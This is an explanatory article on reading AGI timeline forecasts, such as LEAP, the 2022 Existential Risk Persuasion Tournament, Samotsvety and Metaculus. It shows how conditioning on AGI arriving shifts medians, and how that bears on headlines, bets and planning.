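The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered the AGI questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* reports 205 experts and 52 superforecasters in that wave. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

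The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post sets the standard for AGI at the level of a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as "the top human performance", which is higher. The full definition in the main text is the better one to compare with other forecasts. The post mentions no assumptions that forecasters were told to make, so their probabilities presumably include the chance that wars, bans or catastrophes delay or prevent AGI. The forecast horizon is 2100.

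The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before then that AGI exists, so the conversion multiplies each conditional probability by 0.8.

| Date | Probability given agreement before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median is about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those dates. The 25% date moves less, from 2039 to about 2042.

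The remaining 20% includes agreement after 2100 as well as "never", so it is only an upper limit on q. It also includes futures with no panel left to ask.

Strictly, the panellists were forecasting a vote. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a different LEAP question, which asked what share of the panel in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. That share can differ from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might expect almost nobody to choose "rapid" in the other 70% of futures, so their best guess for the share could be close to zero. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the problem did not affect its major findings.

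The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the panel might take years to agree that a qualifying system exists, so its members may expect the system itself to arrive somewhat before these dates.

### Why the medians don't strictly multiply

The 40% for 2050 needn't be the median of the experts' own overall probabilities, as three invented experts show.

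| | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians in the first two columns match LEAP's, and their product is 40%, but the median overall probability is 27%. The two figures differ because Expert 3 thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, while Expert 1 is confident it will come but expects a long wait. If the experts who were most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, the rankings in all three columns would agree and the product would equal the median overall probability.

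The error can also go the other way. With an odd number of experts, medians of 80% and 50% are compatible with a median overall probability anywhere from almost zero to 50%. The extremes would require very odd patterns of answers, but the experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

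The institute could solve the problem by using individual answers. It could multiply each panellist's probability of AGI before 2100 by that person's conditional probability for 2050, then report the median and mean of the results without publishing anyone's answers. Until it does, "roughly 40% by 2050" and "a median near 2057" are reasonable estimates, but the last digit of either figure means little.

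### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 survey, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the medians. For comparison, Samotsvety's group averages from three months later were 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

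| Forecasters | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share of the by-2100 probability that falls by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% | 54% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | just over 40% | 80% | just over 50% |

The LEAP figures come from the multiplication above. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability is 40% by that year and slightly higher by 2050.

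The five groups' probabilities for 2100 are within about ten percentage points of each other, but their probabilities for 2050 range from 20.5% to 63%. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' probability for 2100 rose by five points, while their probability for 2050 doubled. This could mean that they now expect AGI sooner but are hardly more confident that it will come at all.

A change of definition could produce the same pattern. An easier milestone moves the whole curve to earlier dates. This raises the probability a lot around 2050, where the curve is steep, but little near 2100 if the curve has flattened. If we spread the probability that the 2022 superforecasters gave to 2050–2100 evenly over those years, their curve reaches 40% in about 2068. The 2026 superforecasters' curve reaches 40% in 2047, so a milestone that AI could meet about twenty years sooner would explain the whole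 change.

Differences of that size do occur. In the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026, the 50% date for machines doing every occupation was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Portfolio notes that the survey team could not fully explain the gap. The tournament's follow-up survey also shows how much wording matters. It asked about AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 21% that a subset of them had given to Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years.

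But there are two reasons to doubt that definitions explain everything. LEAP's definition doesn't look easier to meet than Bostrom's affirmation, because it requires a commercial product, a limited cost and a majority vote. Also, the experts' figures for 2050 fell slightly between the two surveys, whereas an easier milestone should have raised them. This second reason is weak evidence, since only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question and some of them specialised in nuclear or biological risk.

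The institute has better evidence from asking the same LEAP panellists twice, in 2025 and 2026, to estimate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters raised their estimates by more than the experts did, so a real shift in their AGI timing is likely, though not necessarily one of twenty years. None of these figures shows a change in the ceiling, because even the by-2100 probabilities leave out later arrivals.

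### When the forecaster with the earlier date expects a longer wait

Including "never" can reverse which of two forecasters expects AGI sooner. Suppose A thinks AGI has a 40% chance of never arriving and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years. B is certain that AGI will arrive and thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Assuming AGI eventually arrives, the probability that it has not arrived yet halves every 10 years in A's forecast and every 20 years in B's.

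| Years from today | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 30% | 29% |
| 20 | 45% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 82% |
| 100 | 60% | 97% |

A's unconditional median is 25.8 years and B's is 20, but if each reports only a median given arrival, A seems to expect AGI in half the time B does.

The two curves cross after 11.7 years. Let x be the probability B gives to no arrival by a given date, so B's probability of arrival is 1 − x. A's curve falls twice as fast, so A's probability of arrival is 0.6 × (1 − x²), or 0.6 × (1 − x)(1 + x). The two probabilities are equal when 0.6 × (1 + x) = 1, which gives x = 2/3. Before the crossing, A's probability is higher by at most 1.7 percentage points, so A's apparent lead of ten years makes almost no difference to the chance of AGI in the next decade.

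### Reading headlines

Reports of LEAP's result often lead to this kind of mistake. Lee gives LEAP's median as 2050 without saying that it assumes AGI occurs. Dilmegani keeps the words "conditional on AGI occurring" but leaves out the 80%. He also writes that most surveys put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061. LEAP's 2050 seems to fall near the early end of that range, but the converted date of 2057 is nearer the late end.

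The same page describes a 2019 survey in which 45% of respondents predicted a date before 2060, 34% predicted a later date and 21% said "never". The median answer among all respondents is after 2060. Leaving out the "never" answers moves the median to before 2060, because 57% of the people who gave a date chose one before then.

Reporters can also drop the probability from a forecast and present its date as a deadline. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* states that a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists suggested AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". The survey's 50% date was 2047, which means the respondents as a group thought AGI was as likely to arrive later or never as to arrive by then.

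Converting a headline median to an unconditional one can make a disagreement larger. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These probabilities appear to be unconditional, since the post attributes its very late dates partly to the possibility of being wrong about everything. LEAP's headline median of 2050 is 16 years later than the post's, but its unconditional median is about 23 years later. By 2045, the post's probability is 75% and the LEAP experts' is about 31%. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, because the post's AGI only has to be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

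A reader who can't convert the forecasts should compare their early percentiles, because "never" affects a 25% date much less than a median. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares groups by their 25% dates, including about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters. The reader should also check that the forecasts use the same definition of AGI. The article's table lists Samotsvety and the superforecasters as using the same definition as Metaculus, which includes robotic manipulation, but Samotsvety used a Turing test, and the tournament question behind the 2047 date had no robotics requirement.

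### Reading a revision

A forecaster's median can move because they have changed their mind about timing, about "never", or about both, with opposite effects on the median. For example, if AI systems improve quickly while governments begin to negotiate a permanent ban, a forecaster might expect an earlier arrival if there is one, but also give "never" a higher probability.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
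| Never probability | 20% | 40% |
| Median given arrival | 10 years | 6 years |
| Unconditional median | 14.2 years | 15.5 years |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years | 23% | 26% |

One journalist could report that the forecaster now expects AGI sooner and another that the forecaster expects it later, and both would be quoting accurate figures. The full table shows that the forecaster now considers AGI slightly more likely in the next few years but much less certain to arrive in the long run.

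If only the percentiles are available, comparing how far each one moved can help distinguish a change in timing from a change in the probability of "never". On the ten-year curve, raising q from zero to 20% makes the median 4.2 years later but the 25% date only 1.3 years later. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus's 25% and 50% dates for AGI both moved later by two years over the year to February 2026. These equal shifts suggest that the forecasters changed their view of timing more than their view of "never".

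A revision can also be too large to be plausibly explained by a change in q alone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a curve shaped like the ten-year one, q would have to fall from about 25% to zero to produce that shift by itself. Such a large fall is implausible for a forecaster already inclined to think that AI will reach this milestone, so nearly all of the revision must have been about timing.

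### Placing bets

A bettor needs unconditional probabilities for any contract with a fixed deadline, because the contract pays nothing if the event happens late or never happens. Someone who accepts LEAP's median answers should pay at most 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if most panellists agree by 2050 that AGI exists. If they relied on the headline and paid 50 cents, their expected loss would be 10 cents per contract.

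Market prices for contracts on AGI arriving by a fixed date can be compared without converting for "never", but their definitions must still match. Dilmegani lists an August 2026 price on Kalshi, a prediction market, that implied a 45% chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. The chance that anyone achieves AGI by then, on the same definition, should be at least as high, because another company might get there first.

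A and B agree to within two percentage points throughout the next decade, so they have almost nothing to bet on over that period. For arrival within 50 years, A gives 58% and B gives 82%. Both would expect to profit if A sold B a contract for 70 cents that pays $1 if arrival happens by then, but they would have to wait up to 50 years for the contract to settle.

They could also bet on timing alone by asking whether AGI will arrive within 10 years, given that it arrives within 50. A's answer is 52% and B's is 36%. The organiser would return the stakes if AGI had not arrived within 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives such refunds as one reason prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions. AI forecasting systems need no refunds, but the same article reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly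 worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Anyone who asks such a system for a date given arrival should also ask for the overall probability of arrival by that date and check that the two answers are consistent.

People who expect "never" to come from catastrophe have the same problem with bets as with scores, because nobody may be left to pay them if they are right.

### Choosing a number for a plan

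A government department planning for the next five years needs the probability of AGI within five years. A's 18% and B's 16% would justify nearly the same preparations, so the department can ignore their disagreement about "never". It should not use A's 29% for the same period, because that figure assumes AGI will eventually arrive.

*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that the 10% date should replace the median as the headline figure and as the deadline for preventing catastrophe, because AGI could cause human extinction. The 10% date has the advantage of depending little on q. It is 2.6 years away for A and 3.0 for B. But the right threshold depends on what is at stake. A precaution that would fully prevent a loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. A 10% threshold therefore suits a precaution that costs a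 tenth of what it would save. If the loss is extinction, as Colbourn fears, even a 1% chance could justify a great deal of spending. A worker deciding whether to abandon a good career might reasonably wait for a much higher probability.

Track records are also most useful for near-term plans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that closed by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also scored forecasts against the following period and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. A planner might therefore shift both groups' early dates earlier, but these results are much weaker evidence about the ceiling.

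The probability of "never" matters a great deal for a plan that covers 50 years. A pension fund should allow for a 42% chance of no AGI in that time if it trusts A, or 18% if it trusts B. The expected number of those years without AGI is 28.4 for A and 23.8 for B. If the fund compared their medians given arrival, it would get the wrong answer about which forecaster expects more years without AGI.

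Timing given arrival is the right basis for a choice that matters only if AGI arrives. For example, a foundation dividing a fixed AGI safety budget between quick and slow projects can ignore futures without AGI, because neither kind of project helps in them. A project that takes 15 years is useful only if AGI arrives after that. If AGI does arrive, the chance that it takes more than 15 years is 35% under A's forecast and 59% under B's. If the foundation trusts A, it should favour quicker projects, even though A's unconditional median is later than B's. The probability of never does matter when the foundation decides how much to spend on AGI safety compared with other causes, because A gives AGI only a 60% chance of ever arriving.
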